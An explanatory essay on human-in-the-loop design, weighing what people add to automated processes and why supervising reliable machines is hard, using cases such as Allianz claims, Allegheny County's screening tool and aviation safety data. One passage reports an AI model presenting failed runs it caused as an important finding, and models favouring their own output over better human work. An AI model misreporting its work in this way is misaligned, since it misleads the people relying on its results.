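# Human-in-the-loop design and the risk of removing people from automated processes before their value is understood

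## What is a human in the loop, and why might a role be removed before its value is known?

A human in the loop is a person without whom an automated process cannot produce its decision. The phrase has a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons, and people now also apply it to insurance clerks, doctors and loan officers. Software can often take over the tasks in a job description before anyone has worked out what else the person was doing, so an organisation may remove the role before it knows the role's value.

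Project Nemo, a system that the insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, keeps a human in the loop. It handles claims of under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils during storms and other natural catastrophes. The system has seven AI agents, programs that each handle one part of the job. Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims* describes how they check the cover, verify the weather, screen for fraud and calculate the payout. One agent then summarises what the others decided and why. According to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, the technical part takes under five minutes, after which a claims professional reads the summary and must authorise the payment before the customer receives any money. Allianz chose this design deliberately, and its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* states that "payout decisions are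 never automated".

Now suppose Allianz changed one rule, so that the system paid every claim after an hour unless the clerk stopped it. The clerk could still read the same summary, but would now be a human on the loop, meaning that the system decides by default and a person can stop, change or override it. Removing the clerk would result in full automation, in which no person takes part in or watches over individual decisions while the system runs. Allianz already handles some claims this way. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, and that simple claims led to a payout within a few hours. The software reads the invoice, compares it with the policy data and passes the case to a human expert if it is uncertain. A claim that the software misreads with full confidence would not reach the expert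 this way.

### Constitutive and corrective roles

Not everyone uses the terms this way. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, defines a human in the loop as anyone who actively takes part in an automated process to improve the system or monitor its decisions. That includes both a doctor who uses AI for a first look at an X-ray and a worker who cleans the training data for such a system, though they have very different influence over what happens to a particular patient.

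In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining a person's role by its causal part in the decision, rather than by whether the person is "in" or "on" the loop. A person has a constitutive role, which they compare to a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without something the person does. A person has a corrective role, which is more like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them.

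The difference is easy to miss on older scales that rank automation by degree. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts alone and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. These levels are only one step apart, but for Baum and Laux the person's causal role changes in kind between them. If the clerk doesn't respond, a claim goes unpaid at level 5 and is paid at level 6. When a storm brings in more claims than the clerk can read, the unread claims wait in a queue at level 5 and are paid without review at level 6.

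A clerk who must sign every payment is in the loop even if signing has become purely routine. A clerk who watches, sees nothing wrong and leaves the system alone has made no causal difference to that payment, though they would have vetoed a faulty one. Someone who reads last week's log can change how the system treats next week's claims but cannot undo a decision that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux still count this person as on the loop, in an "asynchronous" way. If payments are instead held until the review is over, the reviewer can stop each one, however long the wait.

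The labels also apply to individual decisions, not to people or products. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could step in. The same driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and unable to correct the braking as it happens. Law can divide a process in a similar way. Since 1 July 2026, Iowa has allowed AI to do the initial review of requests to health insurers for advance approval of treatment, but AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision.

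A person's contribution to a process, in the sense that matters for removal, is the difference in outcomes between the process with them and the same process without them. A clerk who has to approve every payment, and approves them all unread, adds only delay. A supervisor who intervenes twice a year may contribute a great deal. Baum and Laux make a related point about Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation could meet that wording with a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. So neither an organisation chart nor a legal duty to have someone sign is evidence of whether that person contributes much or little.

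### How designers divide the work

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The best-known guide to it is a list of eleven statements in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once.

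Read literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people, but Fitts and his colleagues were more careful in their 1951 report. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that they warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. They also named training and the upkeep of skills among the other things that might matter. Their warning was a good one, since machines now do well at several items in the human column, including pattern perception.

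Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two ways to divide the work other than comparing strengths. "Leftover" allocation automates every function that can be automated and gives people the rest. "Economic" allocation keeps a person in a function only where automating it would cost more than paying the person. Inagaki objects that neither considers what people are like. Operators may not know whether they or the automation are responsible for a given function. *Ghosts in the machines*, by O'Reilly, explains in the context of computer operations that leftover allocation works as planned only if the designers can specify in advance everything the automation should do. They rarely can, so the people assigned the planned leftovers also have to handle whatever the designers failed to foresee. This remaining work is often harder than the old job, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983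 paper on the "ironies of automation".

Researchers disagree about how useful such lists are. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject them in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation changes the work itself rather than simply putting a machine in a person's place. People adapt their skills and routines around it, so asking who does what misses the main effect. De Winter and Dodou reply that approaches based on cooperation between person and machine are useful but do not specify whether a designer should automate a particular function. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) also provides some experimental support for the list. In the experiment, people and a robot shared a physical task that required control of both position and force. The split that followed Fitts, with the person guiding position and the robot supplying force,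 consistently outperformed the reverse. Participants also rated it more useful and satisfying than doing the task without the robot.

That experiment had only two functions, and the experimenters knew both before they began. Real jobs are rarely so well documented. All three strategies (comparison, leftover and economic) start from a list of functions, and nobody allocates a function that is missing from the list. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, lists the method's opening questions: whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety reasons, and whether it is achievable. These do little to uncover missing functions, because both can be answered without asking what the people now in the process contribute.

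### The argument in steps

The case for measuring before removing starts from that gap. It runs as follows.

1. An organisation describes a role by its visible tasks, the ones in the job description or the process chart.
2. It automates those tasks, and checks that the system performs them as well as the person did, or more cheaply.
3. It removes the person. Anything else the person did stops as well, and no report shows the change, because nobody had recorded the work in the first place.
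4. The loss appears later and somewhere else, perhaps in another department's budget or in customers who do not come back. By then the person has left, and restoring the role is costly.

The usual illustration is a hotel doorman. Rory Sutherland, vice-chairman of the advertising group Ogilvy, used it in a 2018 magazine column, *Reducing activities to their core misses the point*, to criticise technologists who define an operation's function very narrowly, strip away everything else and automate what is left. An automatic door opens as well as a doorman does, but it does not recognise a returning guest, provide security or signal that the hotel is a grand one. Sutherland named the mistake the "doorman fallacy" in his 2019 book *Alchemy*. In the passage, quoted in Howard's *Efficient destruction* (2023), he adds hailing taxis and discouraging vagrants to the doorman's unofficial duties, and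 suggests that the doorman may raise the price the hotel can charge for a room. In Thornhill's retelling, *The Doorman Fallacy*, a consultant offers to save the hotel £60,000 a year.

The doorman story fits the steps closely, because the saving shows up at once on the wage bill, while any fall in room rates would come slowly and have several possible explanations. But Sutherland doesn't identify a hotel that removed its doorman or give figures for what happened to its prices, and he says only that room rates "may" be affected. Listing a role's extra functions does not show that they are worth the wage, and plenty of hotels manage with an automatic door.

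Writers have since applied the idea to AI. In an article republished by Stuff, marketing lecturer Gediminas Lipnickas argues that companies now judge employees by their most visible tasks, such as answering phones or taking food orders. He cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reversed 45 job cuts after the union challenged them. He advises that tasks needing human oversight are poor candidates for automation. That is hard to disagree with, but it assumes an organisation already knows which tasks need a person, and finding that out is the difficult part.

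Lawmakers face the same difficulty. In its findings for a 2026 act on AI in health care, the Colorado General Assembly warned that adverse decisions without meaningful human oversight risk "eroding trust between patients, providers, and health-care systems". A claims file does not record that trust, and the finding is the legislature's judgement rather than a measurement of how much trust a human reviewer preserves.

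Chesterton's fence is an older maxim against removing something before understanding its purpose. It comes from "The Drift from Domesticity" (Muehlenberg, 2022, *On Chesterton's Fence*), an essay in G. K. Chesterton's book *The Thing* (cited in a 1929 edition by Stafforini, *Chesterton's fence*). A reformer comes upon a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer refuses and tells the first to go away and think. Only someone who can say what the fence is for may be allowed to destroy it.

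Chesterton's fence, like the argument about automated processes, puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the change. Taken literally, the maxim goes too far, because if a fence can be removed only once its use is found, a fence with no use can never be removed. The maxim also leaves out the ongoing cost of a salary, which a person has and a fence does not. Measuring a person's contribution avoids the first problem, because the result can be zero or negative.

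### What the argument leaves open

Someone can accept all four steps and still think that many roles have no hidden value, because the steps describe how a loss could go unnoticed without establishing that there is one in any given case. The argument is that a role's value should be measured before the role is removed. If a careful comparison finds that the clerk changes nothing, the argument gives no reason to keep the clerk.

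An organisation that measures the value of a role before removing it keeps paying wages in the meantime, and if the person does slow the process down, customers keep waiting. These drawbacks can be smaller than they look. Project Nemo cut processing from days to hours with a claims professional still making the final decision, so by keeping that person Allianz gives up the savings on a wage and the time spent waiting for a signature, but not the whole gain from automation. In other processes, where decisions must come within seconds, the person may be the main obstacle.

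A little arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the role is worth keeping, *L* the loss from removing it by mistake, and *G* the gain forgone during the measurement if the role turns out to be worthless. Leaving aside the cost of the study and the chance that it gives the wrong answer, measuring first is the better bet when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

If the doorman costs £60,000 a year and the study lasts six months, *G* is £30,000. If a mistaken removal would cost the hotel £200,000 before it put things right (an invented figure for *L*), measuring first pays as long as there is at least a 13% chance that the doorman is worth keeping. If the hotel would notice within weeks and could easily hire another doorman, *L* might be only £20,000, and measuring first would pay only if that chance were above 60%. In that case it makes more sense to remove the doorman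 and see what happens, because the removal is an inexpensive way to measure his value.

The argument therefore depends most on its fourth step. It is strong where a loss is slow to appear, hard to trace and expensive to reverse, but weak if the organisation can spot a mistake quickly and put the person back.

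## What do people contribute that a process description leaves out?

The unofficial work people do inside an automated process is hard to see, so researchers have had to look for it in case files, flight recordings and interviews. Most of what they describe is contextual judgement, error correction or trust. Judgement and error correction improve decisions when they work, but a person who inspires trust can make others more willing to accept a decision without improving it.

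### Accuracy is only one purpose

Policymakers often put a person into an automated decision without saying what they want the person to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general rule to an unusual case, or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
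| Justificatory | Give reasons that the people affected can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Show respect for people who would object to a machine alone deciding about them |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job in human hands |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users |

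Only the corrective role directly concerns accuracy, and a person in another role may even reduce it. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades in high-frequency markets, because people are slow. The delay a rubber-stamping clerk adds doesn't help a storm victim waiting for money, but a regulator might want that delay in a market where computers trade faster than anyone can follow.

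Anyone who measures a person's contribution has to choose first which outcomes to count. If a hospital counts only correct diagnoses, a doctor's clear explanations of them won't register as a contribution. The hospital could then replace the doctor with an equally accurate program and learn only from complaints what else the doctor did.

The catalogue also includes roles that few people would defend in public. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a worker who takes the blame when a system fails, whether or not the worker could have prevented it. This role may benefit only the employer. A "warm body" role may do nothing for the decisions, and its benefit goes to the person who keeps the job. A purpose missing from the process description is therefore a weak reason to keep a role until someone has asked who benefits.

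### Judgement about the particular case

A program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. Crootof and colleagues point out that this assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The program is working as its designers intended, but a doctor who knows the patient should adjust the estimate. A process chart that reads "obtain risk score, choose treatment" leaves out that adjustment.

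Inventing examples like that is easier than showing that people at work notice when a machine is wrong. To show it, a researcher needs real cases of machine error and a way to identify them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such cases by accident.

In August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool uses administrative records to predict whether a child will later enter care or be the subject of another call, and it displays a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of entering care reaches 18, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. Some time after the launch, the county found that live database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had been seeing incorrect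 scores. Most of these errors were small, but some were large.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate what the scores should have been and compare them with the workers' decisions. The decisions followed the correct scores, which the workers had never seen, more closely than the scores on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

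Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. Below the highest band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted inflated scores. Workers were therefore better at protecting children whose risk the tool had underestimated than at sparing families unnecessary visits.

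The outcomes of the visits support the workers' judgement. When a worker sent an investigator to a family whose displayed score of 11 to 15 should have been higher, the visit led to services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other investigated families in the same range. This is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score, which is only a prediction. However, the decision to offer services is also a human judgement and could reflect the same biases as the call workers' decisions.

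Some of the workers' success may have come from being able to check the facts another way, since they could listen to the caller and open the same records that the tool was misreading. The study doesn't establish that they had special insight into families. An automatic check on the inputs might have caught some of the same errors, if anyone had known to build one. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and they wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

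The study does not support getting rid of the tool either. After its launch, the share of investigations that ended with no services fell from 63% to 56%, while the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%, so investigators were reaching more of the families who needed them. The workers and the tool each seem to have added something, which comparing either with nothing would have missed.

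Apparently the workers corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs as well as the score. A manager reading the log at the time would have seen many disagreements with the tool and no bug report, and could easily have concluded that the staff were stubborn and that the process would run better without their overrides.

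The hotline's tool was a statistical model with a fixed list of inputs. The AI systems of 2026 can read a whole case file, so much less may now depend on a person's judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something close to this by trying to automate its own jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to human work, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

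*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that AI models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on open-ended work that called for judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, an error that a person checking only the arithmetic would have missed.

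*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models given the test in November reached the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An organisation choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed this large difference in how well they did the job. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a system that might replace the person who checks the work.

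Mollick (2026) observes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps between the newest models and human experts are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, and are harder to describe as a result. A company can put "check that the sources exist" in a procedure, but it is much harder to turn "notice that the main finding is an accident of the set-up" into a step that anyone could follow.

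Epoch's results come from one small research organisation, whose staff chose the tasks and set the standard. They compare a model working alone with what Epoch expects of an employee, so they don't measure how much a person would add by reviewing the model's work. They may also go out of date quickly. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points within weeks. Any estimate of what a person's judgement adds to an AI system should include the date and the model's name.

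### Errors that leave no record

A plane crash leads to an investigation, a list of causes and an entry in a database. If a pilot sees trouble coming and slows down in time, the plane lands normally and nobody investigates. In *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, Holbrook and Null (2023) use an existing term, the "paradox of prevention", for the idea that the absence of failure does not mean that nothing happened.

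Incomplete records can distort decisions about whom to remove from a process. In 2016 Uber, then planning a network of air taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths in flying and concluded that operators would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) object that this assumes pilots make flying less safe overall. Uber's figures came from crashes, so they could include pilots' failures but not their successes.

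In a study for NASA, Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one the statistician Abraham Wald solved during the Second World War. Allied planners wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Aviation has the opposite gap in its data, since investigators study the flights that failed and know little about the ones that succeeded.

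The study draws on safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between two ways of thinking about safety. In Safety I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and people are seen mainly as a source of error. In Safety II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and people help by adjusting their work to conditions that no procedure covers. Holbrook and colleagues regard the two as complementary. Safety II is a reason to study ordinary days as well as accidents.

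Routine flights often deviate from published procedures. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the path and altitudes of the published arrival routes. The flight tracks don't show why the others deviated. Crews may have been avoiding storms or following a controller's instructions, and some may just have been careless. But an engineer who automated the published procedure would be automating something that most of these flights did not fully follow.

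The team interviewed 21 airline pilots during their breaks at a US airport and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event from routine flying. Some of the work they described benefited other people's flights. For example, pilots who had struck a bird reported it over the shared radio frequency so that controllers and the crews behind them could act on the warning. Reporting took some effort and did not help the reporting crew, so a study that judged each crew only by its own flight would have counted the effort but not the benefit.

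The team also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers, who had an average of 33 years' experience. Ten said they adapted to disturbances at least once in every session at their position, and they work several sessions in a shift. Nine said they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure spelled out at least once a week, including seven who said they did so at least once a day. These answers need some caution because the controllers had just sat through a presentation on resilience before the researchers asked how often they displayed it.

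The evidence about record-keeping is firmer. All 12 controllers had filed safety reports, but none had used one to describe in detail what someone did right. They saw adapting to disturbances as "what they get paid to do", so it did not seem worth reporting. The forms also discourage such reports. NASA's national reporting system for aviation offered 14 categories for the type of anomaly and 17 for the main problem, but only four for how a controller responded. The controllers suggested 16 more responses, including correcting a pilot who had repeated an instruction wrongly and anticipating what a pilot would need.

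The researchers then looked for traces of this work in flight recordings. They took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, a warning sign of an unstable approach, and 500 that were not. They trained a machine-learning program on part of this sample to recognise the conditions that tend to precede excess speed at that height. Next, they searched the uneventful flights for moments when the predicted risk rose and then fell. On one flight, the risk dropped after someone reset the target speed to a lower value. On another, the pilot slowed the descent and the airspeed stopped climbing. These look like errors that somebody caught early, but the program's prediction is the only evidence that the aircraft would otherwise have been too fast, and being too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than a crash.

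A second analysis covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must check the rudder and other control surfaces by moving them through their full range, but they may choose when. Almost half did the check at the same right-angled turn onto the taxiway beside the runway. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this is a sensible moment because the crew can see the queue for take-off and has no more navigating to do. Pilots learn this kind of timing from experience, without explicit training. The recordings can't confirm why pilots chose that turn, and the study did not test whether checking there improves safety.

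Holbrook and colleagues have good evidence that unrecorded adaptation is common and that reporting systems are badly designed to capture it. They did not try to measure how many accidents this adaptation prevents.

### The 157,000 interventions

A later calculation comes closer to putting a number on it. Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, combined three figures. Boeing counted 244 million jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, and 388 accidents. Observers on flight decks found that pilots intervene to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Other researchers attribute up to 80% of accidents at least partly to human error. The arithmetic is then:

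- 244 million departures ÷ 388 accidents ≈ 629,000 departures per accident
- 20% of the flights without an accident ≈ 48.8 million flights on which pilots managed a malfunction
- 80% of 388 accidents ≈ 310 accidents involving human error
- 48.8 million ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000 flights with an intervention for each accident involving human error

NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, calls the result a "thought exercise" and concludes that pilots "cause safety every day". The association is a union that campaigns against smaller flight crews. BALPA, the British pilots' union, repeats the figure as a finding, describing it as a NASA study's estimate of how often pilots intervene "to keep flights safe" for each error that contributes to an accident.

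The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is large mostly because accidents are rare. Dividing 20% by 80% gives a quarter, and 157,000 is a quarter of 629,000. If pilots managed malfunctions on only 2% of flights, the ratio would still be almost 16,000. It also rises whenever flying becomes safer, even if pilots do nothing differently. If better autopilots halved the number of accidents, the ratio would double. BALPA quotes a more recent accident rate of one per 0.81 million flights for 2018 to 2022, which would push the ratio above 200,000.

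The calculation also counts different things on the two kinds of flight: malfunctions that pilots managed on successful flights, and human error on accident flights. If we ignored that difference and treated Holbrook's figures as a comparison of flights with and without human involvement, there would be about 6.4 accidents per million flights with it and about 0.4 without. People would seem to make flying 16 times more dangerous, which is absurd, but the same numbers can't show that people make it safer either.

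An intervention is not an averted accident. Some of the malfunctions on those 48.8 million flights would have brought the aircraft down if the crew had ignored them, while others would have inconvenienced the passengers or done nothing at all. Let *q* be the share of these flights that would have ended in an accident without the intervention. Pilots then prevented *q* × 48.8 million accidents, and this exceeds the 310 involving human error if

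*q* > 310 ÷ 48.8 million ≈ 1 in 157,000.

Read this way, the ratio is a break-even point. If one intervention in a thousand averted an accident, pilots prevented nearly 49,000 accidents in the decade. If it was one in a million, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310. Pilots may well exceed such a low threshold, but nobody has observed *q*, because no airline flew the same flights without pilots.

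It isn't obvious what "without pilots" would mean, since nobody proposes to fly a present-day airliner with an empty cockpit. A pilotless aircraft would have its own ways of dealing with malfunctions, and what matters is how many accidents it would have compared with a crewed one. It would not avoid all 310 of the accidents involving human error, since programmers and mechanics make mistakes too, and it would probably have some new kinds of accident.

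Individual emergencies give a better idea of what such an aircraft would have to be able to do. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the US aviation regulator, studied 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. They found that the pilots knew when to depart from a checklist that did not match the situation. When there was no suitable procedure, the pilots worked out a solution by trial and error in the air. Even accident statistics don't show these contributions, because an accident still counts as an accident when the crew keeps it from becoming a catastrophe. Sarter and colleagues chose the cases because the crews succeeded, so the report shows what pilots can do but not how often they do it.

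Error correction can be easier to measure in practice. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its fully automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but the auditors could at least check both kinds for actual fraud. A reviewer can make a large difference and still leave a process with a terrible error rate, as the 44% figure shows.

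### Trust and reassurance

A person in the process can also affect whether others accept its decisions. Someone who loses a job or a parole hearing wants a reason, partly to decide whether to contest the outcome. Crootof and colleagues note that many algorithms can't supply a satisfying one. They cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people regarded a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But it mattered far more to people whether the data was gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party. An organisation that keeps a clerk to make its decisions more acceptable might achieve more by changing where it gets its data.

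Other experiments, on the people who use an algorithm rather than those whose cases it decides, show that users often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if they have clear evidence that it is more accurate than human judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues report in a review of this research that users are more willing to rely on an algorithm if they have some control over its output. The same research found that people will knowingly give up accuracy to get that control.

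In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova asked participants in an online experiment to make predictions and let them choose a recommendation from an algorithm or from another person. Participants chose the algorithm more often if they could adjust its recommendation, but the resulting predictions were less accurate. There is other evidence that overrides can do harm.

Letting people adjust the algorithm can still be worthwhile if they would otherwise refuse to use it. Suppose that predictions are off by 10 points on average with the algorithm, 20 without it, and 12 when users can adjust it (all invented figures). If half of users accept a fixed algorithm, the overall average error is 15. If the option to adjust raises uptake to 80%, the average falls to 13.6, even though predictions made with the algorithm are slightly less accurate. If uptake rises only to 55%, the average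 rises to 15.6, and the organisation would have done better with the fixed algorithm. An employer who can require staff to use the algorithm has less reason to give up accuracy to win their cooperation.

These experiments don't settle whether customers trust a company more because an employee is watching its software. The participants had control themselves, whereas a patient or claimant relies on a stranger's control, usually without seeing it. Customers' added trust is earned if the employee makes the process more reliable or fairer, but it is mere reassurance if they would feel just as confident with an employee who couldn't change anything.

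The Allegheny call workers gave families and the county grounds for trust, at least where the tool had underrated a risk, because they used their own information and their authority to act on it. By contrast, a person in the "stand-in" role in Crootof and colleagues' catalogue may offer only reassurance. Their presence shows that somebody has done something about the risks of automation, even if they check nothing. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this purpose. They also cite Ben Green's argument that requirements for human oversight can lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms without fixing them.

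Reassurance has value to an organisation, because reassured customers complain less and are less likely to leave. But it harms customers if they stop checking decisions they would otherwise have questioned. The reassurance also depends on customers not finding out how little the person does. An insurer whose claims clerk reads the files and one whose clerk signs them unread could easily get the same trust score in a customer survey.

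## Why is it hard for a person to supervise a machine that usually works?

Even a conscientious clerk may start signing claims unread once the software has been right several hundred times in a row, because reading the next file closely is dull and will almost certainly change nothing. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, and that the operator's contribution may matter more as control systems become more advanced.

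### Bainbridge's argument

In Bainbridge's account, designers see operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they try to do without them. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. They also leave the operator an arbitrary mix of tasks they couldn't automate, often with little thought about how anyone would do them.

Once a process is automated, the operator's remaining job is mostly to check that the automatic system is working and, if it isn't, to run the process by hand or call someone who can.

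Running a process by hand takes practice. When experienced operators move a plant from one output level to another, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. Beginners overcorrect, and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the machine may be a beginner again. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. If a reading then looks strange, they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy correction caused it.

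Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in a similar way. Bainbridge thought people learn it by controlling the process and seeing what happens, and would understand and remember little of it from a classroom. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack that practice. If so, an organisation that judges its new arrangement by the first few years will be too optimistic. Software engineer Uwe Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, makes the same point about AI agents, because most of the people who now oversee them learned the work by doing it themselves.

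Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over, to build up a picture of the plant. This picture consisted less of instrument readings than of predictions and half-made decisions that would help with the next few hours. An operator who has to step in suddenly hasn't built up that picture, so they must either act on very little information or spend time they may not have finding out what is going on.

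Bainbridge considered another difficulty with monitoring more serious. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check the system's work. If the rules for a decision can be written out in full, a computer can apply them faster and take more into account than a person can, so nobody can check each step as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it has little reason to rely on that judgement to check the results. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

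That conclusion is too strong for many jobs. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and a clerk who calculates payouts more slowly than the software may still notice that it has paid the same family twice. A supervisor may also have information that the machine lacks. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could listen to the caller and open the records themselves, so they could doubt the tool's score without redoing its calculation. Supervision comes closest to impossible when the person has only the same information as the machine and no simpler way to check its answer.

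### How quickly attention fades

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She drew on the work of Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, airborne radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on, even though they were well trained and motivated.

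Mackworth built a simple imitation of their job called the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white surface one step per second. It skipped a step twelve times every 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. They missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover during a two-hour session. A half-hour break fully restored their performance. A telephone message encouraging them to try harder also did so, but only briefly. Warning them to be especially alert at a certain time did not help.

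The decline is fairly modest. The National Academies chapter reports a drop of about 10% in the first half hour of Mackworth's experiment, with a slower fall afterwards. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75% over the session, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%. People in all three still caught most of the signals. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a missed signal, and for a storm-damage claim it might well be.

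However, those experiments had about 30 signals an hour. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and the supervisor of a reliable plant may wait months for one. Laboratory figures could therefore overstate how well the supervisor would do. On the other hand, real jobs are often more interesting than watching a pointer. In some experiments, people monitored as many as 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. The 2025 review warns against carelessly applying laboratory results to real work.

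Researchers also disagree about what declines. A tired observer may no longer be able to tell a signal from the background, may see it as well as before but be less willing to report anything doubtful, or may have looked away or started thinking about something else. Many studies support the second explanation, that people become more cautious about reporting, possibly because they expect too many signals at first and gradually learn how rare they are. A reviewer who has found one bad claim in 500 is right to expect the next one to be fine, and telling them to concentrate doesn't change the odds. However, this explanation makes it less clear why rest should help as much as Mackworth found.

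### Taking over after watching

People respond more slowly and less well when they must take over a process they were only watching. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem and usually explain it by a loss of situation awareness, the knowledge of what state a process is in, what that implies and what is likely to happen next. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes this loss to poor displays, lapses of vigilance and the disengagement that comes from having nothing to do.

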